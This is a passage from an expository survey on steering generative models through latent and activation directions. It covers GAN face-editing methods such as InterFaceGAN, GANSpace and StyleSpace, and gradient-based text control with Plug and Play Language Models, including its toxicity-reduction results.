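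Bau and colleagues also compared single units in the translation networks with directions that mix many units. They found the directions that two networks had most in common and removed the top five. This lowered BLEU by 15 points, about as much as removing 50 of the top-ranked single units. The directions mostly identified particular words, which suggests that a word's identity is spread over many units, while its position in the sentence is encoded in a few.

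## Directions in image generators, 2015 to 2021

Researchers can control an image generator by altering its input, whereas changing the tense of a translation required altering activations while the network ran. Two images from the same GAN differ almost entirely because their input vectors, called latent codes, differ. To make a person in a generated picture smile, researchers therefore have to find the right vector to add to the latent code.

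### Arithmetic on faces

Radford, Metz and Chintala tried the "king" and "queen" calculation on a generator of faces in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* (2015), two years before the work on the sentiment neuron. Their design became known as DCGAN. They took codes that produced smiling women, subtracted codes that produced women with a neutral expression, and added codes that produced men with a neutral expression. The generator made a smiling man from the result.

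Arithmetic is a harder test for an image generator than for word vectors, because the generator has to make a new image from whatever code results, rather than choose from a fixed list of answers.

The results were unstable with a single code for each concept, but became consistent when the researchers averaged the codes of three images per concept. This is probably because a code determines everything in the image. Subtracting the code for an image of a neutral woman from the code for an image of a smiling woman captures the smile, but also any differences in hair, lighting and pose. Averaging keeps what the three images share and reduces the rest.

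Averaging also keeps the result from becoming too long. Suppose the coordinates vary independently from code to code, each with a variance of 1. Combining three single codes gives each coordinate a variance of 3, so the result is about 1.7 times as long as a typical code, and the generator was not trained on such codes. An average of three codes has a variance of 1/3 per coordinate, so combining three averages brings the variance back to 1.

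Radford, Metz and Chintala also averaged the codes of faces looking left, did the same for faces looking right, and used the difference as a "turn" vector. Adding multiples of it to random codes turned the faces. This is more useful than the smiling man because one vector worked on faces that weren't used to make it. Their paper shows example images without giving a success rate. However, *GANspection* (2019) reports that the arithmetic for smiles also worked on a later generator with much better image quality.

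### A boundary for each attribute

Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, replaced the hand-picked examples with a classifier. Their method, InterFaceGAN, has four steps:

1. Draw 500,000 random codes z, each with 512 numbers, and generate a face from each.
2. Score every face for an attribute, such as age, with a separate network that recognises attributes in photographs.
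3. Take the 10,000 faces with the highest scores and the 10,000 with the lowest, and fit a linear classifier to 70 per cent of their codes. Its boundary is a flat surface in the latent space. Let n be the vector of length 1 that is perpendicular to this surface.
4. Edit any face by generating an image from z + αn, where α sets the strength and sign of the change.

The method assumes that the score is λ(n · z), where λ is a constant and n · z is the position of the code relative to the boundary. Under this assumption, the edit raises the score by λα for every face.

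The classifier is a linear probe. A probe on a language model may find information that the model does not use, but this is less of a problem here because the generator makes each image from a random code. If the faces on one side of the boundary are older, something in their codes must have made them older.

Shen and colleagues tested the boundaries on a progressive GAN, a generator that learns to make small images before large ones. They used the remaining 6,000 high- and low-scoring faces, then the 480,000 faces with scores in between.

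| Correct side of the boundary | Pose | Smile | Age | Gender | Eyeglasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High- and low-scoring faces | 100.0% | 96.9% | 97.9% | 98.7% | 95.6% |
| All other faces | 90.3% | 78.5% | 75.3% | 84.2% | 80.1% |

The first row leaves out the difficult cases, such as middle-aged people. Accuracy may be lower in the second row because the real boundaries are not flat, or only because the scoring network makes more mistakes on ambiguous faces.

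Moving a code across the boundary changed the attribute gradually, even for pose, where the classifier had only learned to distinguish left from right. Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020) edited 2,000 faces and scored them again in *InterFaceGAN*, a longer version of the work. Moving along the smile direction raised the smile score by 0.60 on average. Moving along the eyeglasses direction raised the eyeglasses score by only 0.24, while the score for being male rose by 0.37.

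### Age and eyeglasses

The eyeglasses edit changed gender because the two directions overlap. In the model that Shen and colleagues assume, the codes vary equally in all directions and the scores are linear. It follows that the correlation between two scores across random faces equals the cosine similarity of their directions. The numbers they measured roughly agree with this:

| Pair of attributes | Cosine similarity of the directions | Correlation of the scores |
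|---|---|---|
| Age and gender | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Age and eyeglasses | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Gender and eyeglasses | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Age and smile | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Older men in the training photographs were more likely to wear glasses, and the generator had learned to reproduce this correlation.

To change one attribute without the other, Shen and colleagues subtract the shared part of the direction. If n₁ is the direction for the attribute to change and n₂ the direction for the one to keep, they move the code along

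n₁ − (n₁ · n₂) n₂.

Suppose codes have only two numbers, the age direction is n₁ = (1, 0) and the eyeglasses direction is n₂ = (0.38, 0.925). Their product is 0.38, as in the table. Adding 3n₁ to a code raises the age reading by 3 and the eyeglasses reading by 3 × 0.38 = 1.14, which may be enough to put glasses on the face. The corrected direction is

(1, 0) − 0.38 × (0.38, 0.925) = (0.856, −0.352).

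Its product with n₂ is 0, so moving along it leaves the eyeglasses reading unchanged. Its product with n₁ is 0.856, so we must add about 3.5 times this vector to raise the age reading by 3. This moves the code only 8 per cent further than before.

Bolukbasi and colleagues used the same formula to remove gender from word vectors. Here it is applied to the edit rather than to the image's code, so a person who already wears glasses keeps them. Preserving several attributes requires subtracting the edit's projection onto the whole space that their directions span. In the published examples, this made people older without making them more masculine. However, the method preserves only attributes with a known direction, and in one example the hair blended into the background.

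The correction also fails for age and glasses in StyleGAN, a later design that passes the random code z through a small network and gives the result, w, to every layer of the generator. In the space of these vectors, called W, the directions for different attributes are almost perpendicular, so subtracting the projection changes almost nothing, and making a face older still tends to add glasses. Shen and colleagues think that StyleGAN learned an age direction that already includes glasses, because old age and glasses often occur together in the training data. The angle between two directions therefore does not show whether the attributes can change separately.

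### A direction for image quality

Shen and colleagues also treated image quality as an attribute. They labelled 4,000 badly generated faces by hand, fitted a boundary in the same way and moved the codes of bad faces towards the good side. In their examples, the distortions gradually disappear.

They were surprised that the latent space contained this information. But the generator does not have to keep track of its own failures for the method to work. It is enough if failures are more common in some parts of the latent space and one can leave those parts by moving in a common direction. The evidence is again a set of examples, without figures for how many faces improved or how much else about them changed. (Researchers have since tried to find a similar direction for the quality of program code in language models.)

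### Finding directions without labels

InterFaceGAN finds only attributes for which someone has a classifier. In 2020, several groups searched for directions first and let people name them afterwards.

Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020), in *GANSpace*, used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. This would be useless for the random codes z, because they vary equally in all directions. The researchers therefore computed w for many random codes and analysed those vectors. They edit an image by replacing w with

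w′ = w + Vx,

where the columns of V are the directions and each number in x works like a slider. BigGAN, a generator for 1,000 categories of objects and animals, has no such second space. For it, they analysed the activations of the first layer and then used regression to find the matching directions in z.

In a StyleGAN2 model of cats, holding the first eight sliders fixed and randomising the other 504 kept the pose roughly constant while the cat and the background changed. Randomising the first eight and fixing the rest changed the pose and kept the appearance. Eight random directions did not separate pose from appearance in this way. But the sliders do mix concepts. In a model of human faces, the second slider changed both head rotation and gender. Every layer of StyleGAN receives w separately, so a direction can be added at only some layers. Applying the second slider to only the first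 three layers gave a fairly pure rotation.

A method called SeFa does not even need random codes. Shen and Zhou (2020), in *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs*, look only at the first thing the generator does to a code, which is to compute

y = Az + b.

Adding αn to the code z changes y by αAn, whatever z is. A direction for which An is zero has no effect. Shen and Zhou therefore look for the unit-length directions n that make An longest. These are the eigenvectors of AᵀA with the largest eigenvalues, and finding them takes less than a second. *OptGAN* (2022) points out that this method is nearly the same as a principal component analysis of the weights.

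Both methods look for large variations, which are not always the ones a user wants. On the progressive GAN, the best direction SeFa found for eyeglasses was the same as its direction for gender. Moving along it raised the gender score by 0.55 and the age score by 0.46, but the eyeglasses score by only 0.09. Shen and Zhou explain that glasses are too small a variation for SeFa to find. Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan (2023), in *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization*, found that GANSpace edits can be highly entangled, and that a related analysis that looks for statistically independent components separates concepts better.

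Voynov and Babenko (2020), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space*, instead look for directions that a second network can tell apart. They start with K directions and repeatedly shift a random code along one of them by a random amount ε. The second network receives the images from before and after the shift and predicts the direction and ε. Training adjusts this network and the directions together while leaving the generator fixed. If two directions both changed a mixture of lighting and pose, the network would confuse them, so training should push the directions towards changes that are easy to distinguish.

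Eleven people with experience in machine learning or computer vision then judged whether each direction had the same effect on different images and changed only one easily interpreted feature. The table shows how often they said yes.

| Directions | Handwritten digits | Anime faces | Photographic faces | BigGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6% | 0% | 29% | 19% |
| Single coordinates of the code | 0% | 0% | 22% | 66% |
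| Learned | 47% | 26% | 30% | 69% |

The method clearly helped with digits and anime faces. For photographic faces, it did no better than random directions by this measure, although the second network distinguished the learned directions with 90 per cent accuracy, compared with 60 per cent for random ones.

In BigGAN, single coordinates were nearly as interpretable as learned directions and much more so than random ones. One likely reason is that this version of BigGAN splits the code and sends different coordinates to different layers, which makes the coordinate axes different from other directions. The learned directions still covered more kinds of change. Of the interpretable learned directions, 45 per cent changed geometry, such as position or size, compared with 17 per cent of the interpretable single coordinates.

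One of the learned directions in BigGAN turned the background white and left the main object largely unchanged. Researchers would probably not have trained a classifier for this effect. Voynov and Babenko used the direction to mark the object in generated images automatically, then trained another network on these images to find the main object in real photographs. This network did about as well as other methods that use no hand-drawn outlines.

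### How far an edit can go

Shen and colleagues found that edits near the boundary work well, but that beyond a distance of about 5 the face no longer looks like the original person. Random codes almost never lie that far out, because n · z follows a standard normal distribution and falls outside the range from −5 to 5 less than once in a million draws. As α grows, αn outweighs z in the new code z + αn, so all faces approach the same extreme example.

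Less extreme edits also alter identity. Shen and colleagues used a face-recognition network to measure how different a person looked after an edit, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the progressive GAN, the difference was 0.24 for smiling, 0.55 for eyeglasses and 0.61 for gender. Editing in StyleGAN's W space lowered these numbers to 0.21, 0.37 and 0.40.

A second limit comes from the training data. Jahanian, Chai and Isola (2019), in *On the "steerability" of generative adversarial networks*, studied changes that ordinary software can make to a picture, such as zooming, shifting or recolouring it. This gave them a target for each edit without any labels. They looked for the direction w that minimises the average of

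L(G(z + αw), edit(G(z), α)),

where G is the generator, edit is the software and L measures the difference between two images. For each type of edit, they trained one direction for all the categories in BigGAN.

The effect of the same direction varied widely between categories. It could turn a red sports car blue and make a jellyfish red, but it could not recolour a fire engine or a yellow goldfinch. Zooming in on a Persian cat worked only up to a certain size. Nearly all fire engines in the training images are red, while sports cars come in many colours, so the researchers suspected that an edit can change an image only within the range of variation in the training data.

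To test this, they took 100 categories and measured how much each varied in the training images, for example in the size of the object. They then moved codes as far as possible in both directions without making the images unrealistic, and compared the average sizes at the two ends. The edit changed the size of laptops, which appear in many sizes in the training images, much more than the size of robins, which varies little. Across categories, the correlation between the two measures was 0.59 for brightness, 0.37 for zoom, and 0.28 and 0.39 for horizontal and vertical shifts.

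These correlations are statistically significant but moderate, so the variety of the training data explains only part of the differences. StyleGAN, for example, could produce green faces even though none occur in its training data. Paths that could curve gave similar results overall to straight ones, so the limits don't seem to come from using straight lines.

Changing the training data gives better evidence. Jahanian and colleagues trained one generator on ordinary handwritten digits and another on digits they had shifted, zoomed and rotated. Edits to the second generator's images came closer to the target and kept the digits intact over a wider range. Training the generator and the direction together helped more. But on a set of small colour photographs, none of these methods produced realistic edits, and joint training did worst.

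The training data also limit which attributes can occur together. In GANSpace, the wrinkle slider aged adults but hardly affected children, and the lipstick slider had little or no effect on men. Making a car sportier put it on an open road, while making it more of a family car moved it to woods or city streets, probably because advertisements show cars in these settings. *GAN "Steerability" without optimization* (2020) likewise notes that biased data can restrict how far an edit goes and can tie one edit to another. Projection can help separate linked edits, but making a fire engine blue requires a generator trained on more varied pictures.

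### Single channels in generators

All these methods change the code. Researchers can also look inside the generator, where each layer produces a stack of feature maps. Each map is a grid of numbers covering the image, and researchers treat it as one unit, also called a channel.

Radford, Metz and Chintala had already tried to remove windows from generated bedrooms in this way. They marked 52 windows in 150 images, trained a linear probe to distinguish window positions from other positions, and removed all 200 channels that the probe weighted positively. The generator then mostly stopped producing windows and sometimes replaced them with doors or mirrors, but image quality fell.

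Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) made this systematic in *GAN Dissection*. (This is a different Bau from the first author of the translation study.) They first compared each channel with the output of a network that outlines objects in images. They counted a channel as marking an object wherever its value exceeded a threshold. The score is the area marked by both the channel and the network, divided by the area marked by at least one of them. One channel in a generator of dining rooms matched tables with a score of 0.34, although the tables differed in colour, material and viewpoint. In total, 31 of the 512 channels in that layer matched tables or parts of tables. In a generator of living rooms, 65 channels matched sofas.

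A channel that matches tables need not cause the generator to draw them. To measure this, Bau and colleagues set a group of channels to zero (ablation) or to a fixed high value (insertion) and calculated

effect = (average amount of the object after insertion) − (average amount after ablation).

Researchers found that an object usually depends on more than one channel. Trying every group of channels would take far too long, so they gave each channel a weight between 0 and 1 and used gradients to find the weights with the largest effect, with a penalty that favours small groups. In a generator of churches, ablating more and more of the tree channels made the trees smaller and fewer but left the buildings in place. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) reports that the generator even filled in the walls and windows the trees had hidden.

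Inserting objects was more limited. That paper used the 20 channels that best matched doors. It was easy to add a door to a building, especially where there was already a window, but nearly impossible to add one to a tree or the sky. The output of the later layers evidently also depends on the surroundings, so turning on the door channels does not guarantee a door. *On the Units of GANs* (2019) also describes improving bad images by finding and ablating the channels that caused visible faults.

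The strongest results for single channels came from StyleGAN2. *StyleSpace Analysis* (Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman, 2020) examined the numbers that this generator computes from w at each layer, each of which scales a single channel. Of the 9,088 numbers, 6,048 act on feature maps and the rest on the conversion to colour.

To find the channels for an attribute, they took images that show it, such as portraits of people with grey hair. They calculated how far each channel's number was from its overall average, in standard deviations. A channel ranked highly if this difference was large on average and varied little across the examples. For the main test, they used 1,000 examples per attribute and checked the top 30 channels by eye. For 16 of 26 attributes, at least one channel changed the attribute without obvious side effects. Gender and grey hair had one such channel each, while bangs had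 several that produced different styles. When they repeated the search for three attributes with fewer examples, 10 to 30 were often enough.

For the other ten attributes, including "young" and "chubby", they found no such channel. But wrinkles, grey hair and eyeglasses, which are all related to age, each had channels of their own. Making a person look younger therefore requires changing several channels at once, which means moving along a direction.

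Wu and colleagues compared their single-channel edits with edits along InterFaceGAN and GANSpace directions for gender, grey hair and lipstick. They matched the edits by how much each changed a classifier's score for the target attribute, then measured how much the scores for other attributes changed. The single-channel edits changed other attributes the least for all three targets and at every strength, and they also changed the person's identity less. Adding lipstick with InterFaceGAN sometimes produced a different person, and adding grey hair with GANSpace also made the face older.

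The comparison suggests that a single channel is better for a narrow, clearly visible attribute, and that a broad attribute like age needs a direction. It covers only attributes that have a suitable channel, so it does not show that channels are better in general. A direction within StyleSpace might do better still, but Wu and colleagues leave this to future work.

The result also depends on which space is measured. In W, single coordinates usually changed several attributes at once. Wu and colleagues explain that each coordinate of W affects all the channels in a layer, while each StyleSpace coordinate affects only one. They scored each space from 0 to 1 on how far each attribute depends on a single coordinate. The original code scored 0.21, W scored 0.57 and StyleSpace scored 0.87. This fits the argument about why LSTM gates and feed-forward blocks might favour single units.

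To edit a real photograph, a researcher first has to find numbers from which the generator reproduces it. Searching directly in StyleSpace gave the closest match but the least natural edits, and searching in W did the reverse. StyleSpace has so many numbers to adjust that the search can end at a combination unlike any the generator normally uses. Wu and colleagues got better results by training a network to estimate the numbers and then adjusting them only slightly.

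### Diffusion models

Diffusion models have since replaced GANs for most image generation. They start with random noise the size of the image, or of a compressed version of it, and remove the noise over many steps. They have no short code that can be shifted once at the start with a predictable effect. Researchers have instead found directions in the activations of the network that removes the noise, especially in its narrowest layer, where adding the same vector at every step can make different faces smile. But most users control these models by changing the text prompt.

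## Plug-and-play language models, 2019: steering with a classifier's gradient

Most of the methods for image generators find a direction and add it to many latent codes. Another approach computes a new direction for each input, using a classifier that scores the output for the wanted property. The gradient of that score gives the small change to the network's internal numbers that raises the score fastest. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models* (PPLM), used such gradients to control the topic and sentiment of text from a transformer without retraining it. They took the idea from work on images by Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*.

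### A generator with a replaceable classifier

If x is an image and a is a property, such as showing a volcano, the rules of probability give

p(x | a) ∝ p(x) p(a | x).

The first factor is how likely the image is in general, and the second is the probability that it shows a volcano. The sign ∝ means the two sides are equal up to a factor that is the same for every x. Suppose image A is four times as likely as image B in general, but the probability of a volcano is 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B. The products are in the ratio 0.4 to 0.9, so among images of volcanoes, B is more than twice as likely as A. The two factors can come from networks that different people trained for different purposes.

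To draw images from this combination, Nguyen and colleagues start with some x and repeatedly apply

x ← x + ε₁ ∂log p(x)/∂x + ε₂ ∂log p(a | x)/∂x + noise.

The ε₁ term moves x towards a more typical image of any kind, the ε₂ term moves it towards a higher classifier score, and the noise makes the results more varied. Without the ε₁ term, the search can end at "fooling" images, which score highly although people cannot recognise anything in them. To estimate this term, Nguyen and colleagues trained a network to remove noise from its input. The network's output minus its input points roughly towards more typical images.

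Their best version changes a generator's input code instead of the pixels. It gives the classifier's gradient a weight of 1 and the ε₁ term a weight of 0.00001, probably because the generator already makes mostly realistic images.

The main advantage is that one can replace the classifier and keep the generator. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced a classifier for 1,000 categories, mostly objects and animals, with one for 205 kinds of scene, the generator produced alleys and hotel rooms, which were not among the categories in its training data. When they used a captioning network instead, the generator produced images to match a sentence, but these were lower quality, and some were again fooling images.

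### From images to text

In PPLM, p(x) comes from the 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a transformer from OpenAI. The factor p(a | x) comes from an attribute model, which is either a list of words or a small classifier. Madotto, Molino and Liu (2019) explain in *Controlling Text Generation with Plug and Play Language Models* that the attribute model can be tiny because recognising positive text is easier than writing it. They also considered generating texts until one had the desired property, but this could take an extremely long time if the property is rare.

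Dathathri and colleagues change numbers that GPT-2 stores while it generates text. They don't change the text directly because it consists of separate tokens, so a sentence can't be changed by a small amount the way a pixel can. In each attention layer, a transformer computes two vectors for every token, a key and a value. To process a later token, it compares that token's query, a third vector, with the earlier keys. The better a key matches, the more its value contributes to what the layer adds to the residual stream.

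Programs usually store the keys and values to avoid recomputing them for each new token. Let H_t be everything stored up to step t. Given the current token, the earlier text affects the next prediction only through H_t, so it is enough to change H_t and leave all other activations alone.

### How PPLM chooses one token

For every token it generates, the program goes through these steps:

1. It runs GPT-2 on the current token and the stored keys and values, which gives a probability for every possible next token.
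2. It uses the attribute model to compute a score, log p(a | H_t + ΔH_t). The change ΔH_t is zero at first.
3. It computes the gradient g of this score with respect to every key and value it may change. GPT-2's weights stay fixed.
4. It updates the change by the rule ΔH_t ← ΔH_t + α g / |g|^γ.
5. It repeats steps 1 to 4 until it has made between 3 and 10 updates.
6. It runs GPT-2 once more with H_t + ΔH_t and draws the next token from the ten most likely ones.

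In step 4, α is the step size and |g| is the length of the gradient, which the program calculates separately for each layer. If γ is 1, every update has length α, however long the gradient is. For example, a gradient of (3, 4) has length 5, so with α = 0.03 the update is (0.018, 0.024).

For sentiment, Dathathri and colleagues used ten updates with α = 0.03 and γ = 1. For most topics they used three updates with α = 0.01 and γ = 1.5, and changed only the keys and values of the five most recent tokens. They also divided the gradient by the largest gradient length so far in the text instead of the current one. This makes the program push less where a topic word is unlikely to fit, because they wanted a topic word to appear at least once in a passage but not at every step.

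### The two kinds of score

For a topic, the attribute model is a list of words w_1, ..., w_k, and the score is

log p(a | x) = log Σ_i p_{t+1}(w_i),

where p_{t+1}(w_i) is the probability that w_i comes next. This needs no training. Dathathri and colleagues made lists for seven topics, including science, politics and religion. Related words that are not on the list also became more likely. One text on science contained "question" and "philosophers" before the first listed word, "laws".

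Common words dominate this score. Its gradient is an average of the gradients for the individual words, weighted by each word's current probability. If "sport" has a probability of 0.009 and "classify" has 0.001, "sport" gets 90 per cent of the weight. The ICLR Blog Track's *PPLM Revisited* (2022), which repeated and extended some of the experiments, tried a list with "sport" and three words from machine learning, and most of the resulting text was about sport. Giving the rarer words more weight in the sum helped.

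Sentiment is harder to express as a list of words, so Dathathri and colleagues trained a linear probe for it on sentences from film reviews. The probe takes the average of GPT-2's output vectors over the text and has 1,025 parameters for each of five classes, from very negative to very positive.

The probe should also take the next token into account, but the program has not chosen it yet, and a random draw has no useful gradient. Dathathri and colleagues therefore feed GPT-2 a mixture of all token vectors, weighted by their current probabilities. If o_1, o_2, ... are the output vectors, the score is

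log p(a | x) = log f(o_1, ..., o_{t+1}, o_{t+2}),

where f is the probability the probe gives to the wanted class and o_{t+2} is the output for the mixture. Changing the keys and values changes the mixture smoothly, so this score has a gradient.

### Two brakes on the loss of fluency

Following the attribute score alone soon ruins the text. Madotto and colleagues give the example "great great great great great", the text equivalent of a fooling image. PPLM has two ways to keep the output close to what GPT-2 would normally write.

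The first adds a penalty to the score before the program computes the gradient. The penalty is 0.01 times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

Σ_w p̃(w) log [ p̃(w) / p(w) ],

where p is GPT-2's original probability for a token and p̃ is the probability after the change. This is zero if the two sets of probabilities are equal, and grows as they move apart. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with modified probabilities (0.6, 0.4) and original probabilities (0.1, 0.9). The divergence is then 0.6 log 6 + 0.4 log 0.44, or about 0.75.

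The second brake, geometric-mean fusion, acts after the updates. The program draws the next token with a probability proportional to

p̃(w)^γ_gm p(w)^(1−γ_gm),

where the exponent γ_gm is usually between 0.8 and 0.95. With an exponent of 0.9, the two tokens in the example get

0.6^0.9 × 0.1^0.1 ≈ 0.502 and 0.4^0.9 × 0.9^0.1 ≈ 0.434.

Dividing by their sum gives about (0.54, 0.46). The original probabilities restrain the steering only weakly. Even a token with an original probability of one in a million has its weight multiplied by 0.25, so strong enough steering can still make it likely.

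This explains why the safeguards can fail when the step size α is large. Dathathri and colleagues used the science word list to steer continuations of "The potato" at different step sizes. At 0.0001 the text described an ordinary vegetable, and at 0.01 it cited researchers from Johns Hopkins University. At 0.05 it kept repeating "experiment", a word on the list. In other examples, stopping the updates after 20 tokens reduced the repetition.

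The best settings are hard to find. The ICLR Blog Track post compared 400 combinations of settings and found that those that made the text more fluent, by an automatic measure, also tended to make it more repetitive.

### Results from human raters

Dathathri and colleagues compared GPT-2 with and without the updates, each with and without reranking. Without reranking, they generated a single text. With it, they generated ten, discarded very repetitive ones, and kept those with the highest attribute score, three for topics and one for sentiment. The topic test used 20 openings, such as "In summary", and the sentiment test used 15, such as "The potato" and "The lake". Raters judged whether the texts matched the target and scored their fluency from 1 to 5.

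| Method | Right topic | Fluency (topic) | Right sentiment | Fluency (sentiment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 11.1% | 3.60 | 19.3% | 3.54 |
| Reranking only | 15.8% | 3.68 | 41.5% | 3.65 |
| Updates only | 46.9% | 3.39 | 39.6% | 2.79 |
| Updates and reranking | 51.7% | 3.52 | 73.7% | 3.29 |

For topics, the updates account for nearly all the improvement. Reranking adds little because few or none of the ten ordinary texts are often on the topic. Even with both methods together, success varied a lot between topics, from 27 per cent for the military to 69 per cent for politics.

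For sentiment, averaged over the positive and negative targets, the updates alone did no better than reranking ordinary texts, and they lowered fluency by 0.75 points. They raised the share of suitable texts from 4 to 42 per cent when the target was positive, but only from 35 to 38 per cent when it was negative. Dathathri and colleagues also trained a classifier for clickbait, for which the updates alone lowered the share from 36 to 33 per cent.

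Yet adding the updates to reranking helped in all three cases. For negative texts, the share rose from 55 to 73 per cent, and for clickbait from 49 to 61 per cent. The updates may produce more texts that clearly have the property but also more broken ones, many of which reranking can then remove.

A separate classifier, trained on IMDB reviews, gave the same overall pattern as the raters, with accuracy of 52 per cent for GPT-2, 62 for reranking, 64 for the updates and 79 for both together. This check was useful because reranking uses the same attribute model as the updates, so it might select texts that fool that model.

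The sentiment test is also harder than the one Adelani and colleagues ran on the sentiment neuron, because most of the openings are neutral, rather than reviews that already have the target sentiment. Dathathri and colleagues also tried a few openings with the opposite sentiment, using two or three times the usual step size. For a positive target, "The food is awful" continued with "but there is also the music, the story and the magic!" They give only examples, not a success rate.

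Other examples show that a text can use words from a topic's list without being about the topic. With the opening "The pizza" and the topic of outer space, one text described a restaurant with "two additional space spaces". In the blog post's test of the published code on "The potato" with the military list, only one of three texts contained a listed word. After tuning, all three did, but none made a real connection between the military and potatoes.

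The opening often matters more than the attribute model. The same researchers found that a list of 50 machine-learning terms, used without an opening, produced text that was technical but not about machine learning. The opening "The model is trained on the Iris dataset" (a standard practice dataset) produced text on the right subject without the list. The researchers judged these results by reading examples, so the results don't show how large the difference is.

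Word lists also seem unsuited to controlling style. The blog post describes an attempt to make texts easier to read with a list of the 1,000 most common English words. The share of words from this list rose from 61 to 79 per cent, but readability improved on two measures and got worse on two others.

### Comparison with CTRL and weighted decoding

The usual alternative was to train a language model for control from the start. In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a model with 1.63 billion parameters on 140 gigabytes of text. Each passage began with a code for its source, such as Wikipedia or Amazon reviews, so the model learned p(x | c), the probability of text x given code c. To get a favourable review, a user starts the text with the code for reviews and a rating of 5.0. Training took about two weeks on 256 cores of Google's specialised processors, and adding a new code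 requires more training.

Weighted decoding, an alternative that takes less computation, changes only the output probabilities. For topics, Dathathri and colleagues made every listed word 11 times as likely as before, relative to the other words. For sentiment, they multiplied each token's probability by the classifier's estimated probability that the text would have the right sentiment with that token added.

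They compared each alternative with the full version of PPLM, which includes reranking:

| Alternative | Right topic | PPLM on the same task | Right sentiment | PPLM on the same task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL | 50.0% | 56.0% | 76.7% | 70.0% |
| Weighted decoding | 35.7% | 47.8% | 18.9% | 61.1% |

(PPLM's scores differ between rows partly because CTRL had suitable codes for only five of the seven topics. Raters also judged texts in pairs, so a score may depend on the other text in the pair.)

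PPLM and CTRL did about equally well. The sentiment comparison covered only 30 texts from CTRL, so the 6.7-point gap amounts to two texts. PPLM had the advantage of choosing from ten attempts while CTRL had one, but CTRL is more than four times as large as GPT-2. CTRL's results depended heavily on the control code, with 100 per cent of texts on topic for religion and 25 per cent for law.

Weighted decoding scored lower than PPLM, but it did not use reranking. PPLM's updates without reranking are a fairer comparison, and they also scored higher than weighted decoding, with 46.9 per cent for topics and 39.6 per cent for sentiment. Dathathri and colleagues conclude that changing the model's internal state works better than changing its output directly, because raising the probability of listed words does not make related words more likely. This does not hold for every topic, since weighted decoding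 succeeded on 63 per cent of legal texts and PPLM on 41 per cent in the four-way comparison.

For sentiment, weighted decoding did no better than plain GPT-2. The problem may be the classifier rather than the approach. The classifier averages over the whole text, so one more token hardly changes its estimate, and all candidate tokens get nearly the same weight. GeDi, FUDGE and DExperts later used better-suited models to change the output probabilities.

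### Pushing away from toxic text

PPLM can also reduce a property by following the gradient in the opposite direction. Dathathri and colleagues tried this with a one-layer classifier for toxic comments. Four volunteers then labelled texts that GPT-2 generated with and without the updates.

The first test used ten nonsensical openings that a program had optimised to make GPT-2 produce racist text. Steering reduced the share of toxic texts from 63.6 to 4.6 per cent of 500. With three ordinary openings, each the name of an ethnic or religious group, the number fell only from 15 to 10 out of 150. The change was not statistically significant for any of the three, and for one opening the number rose from 4 to 5.

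The large drop therefore applies to an unusual kind of input. Those openings had been tuned to GPT-2's exact computation, so almost any disturbance might have made them less effective. A random push of the same size would be a good control, but Dathathri and colleagues report none.

*RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a collection of 100,000 sentence openings from the web, provides stronger evidence. The paper reports the chance that an automatic scorer rates at least one of several continuations as toxic. PPLM lowered this chance from 0.88 to 0.49 for openings that were already toxic, and from 0.48 to 0.17 for the others.

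Part of this drop comes from how the researchers measured it. They generated 25 continuations per opening with plain GPT-2 but only 10 with PPLM, and a smaller set is less likely to include a toxic one. If the continuations are independent, plain GPT-2 with 10 continuations per opening would score between 0.57 and 0.88 on toxic openings and between 0.23 and 0.48 on the others. PPLM's results are below both ranges, so it seems to reduce toxicity, but possibly by much less than the published drop.

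The same problem makes it hard to say whether PPLM did better than further training on non-toxic text, which scored 0.59 and 0.23 with 25 continuations. The researchers used fewer continuations for PPLM because it was slow, taking 14 seconds per text compared with 0.2 seconds for GPT-2. PPLM runs the model forwards and backwards several times for each token.

### A push that depends on the text

PPLM recalculates its change to the activations for each token, based on the text so far, the attribute model and the changes already made. Later methods, including the one in *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026), often add the same vector to the activations for every text and token.

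For example, suppose h₁ measures how favourable a word is, h₂ is normally 1 but −1 after "not", and the sentiment of the phrase is the product h₁h₂. The activation for "good" is (1, 1), with a sentiment of 1, and for "not good" it is (1, −1), with a sentiment of −1. The gradient of the product is (h₂, h₁), which is (1, 1) for "good" and (−1, 1) for "not good".

| Push | "good" | "not good" |
|---|---|---|
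| None | 1 | −1 |
| Fixed vector (0.5, 0) | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| 0.5 times the gradient | 2.25 | −0.25 |

The fixed vector makes the negated phrase more negative, whereas the gradient raises the sentiment in both cases. Shafran and Geva found similar reversals in real language models.

However, using a gradient doesn't guarantee that the direction changes with the text. Suppose a linear classifier with weights w reads the activation h directly and gives the probability σ(w · h). The gradient of its logarithm is

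(1 − σ(w · h)) w,

which always points along w. If γ is 1, the normalisation also removes the difference in length, and every update is the same fixed vector. PPLM's classifier is linear too, but it reads GPT-2's final output, while the program changes keys and values in earlier layers. The direction depends on the text because the computation between them is nonlinear.

Some later methods make the classifier itself nonlinear. *Beyond Linear Steering* (2025) trains one nonlinear classifier for several properties on a model's activations and uses its gradients to steer towards some properties and away from others. According to *ORBIT* (2026), such classifiers can capture more complex structure than a fixed direction, but they require training.

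The training can require a lot of data. RE-Control (2024) adds a change u_t to the vector just before the output layer, and finds u_t by gradient ascent on a small network that predicts how well the finished answer will score. According to *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (2025), this network's training data came from 349,000 prompts. *Pref-CTRL* (2026) edits the vector the same way but also trains the small network on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

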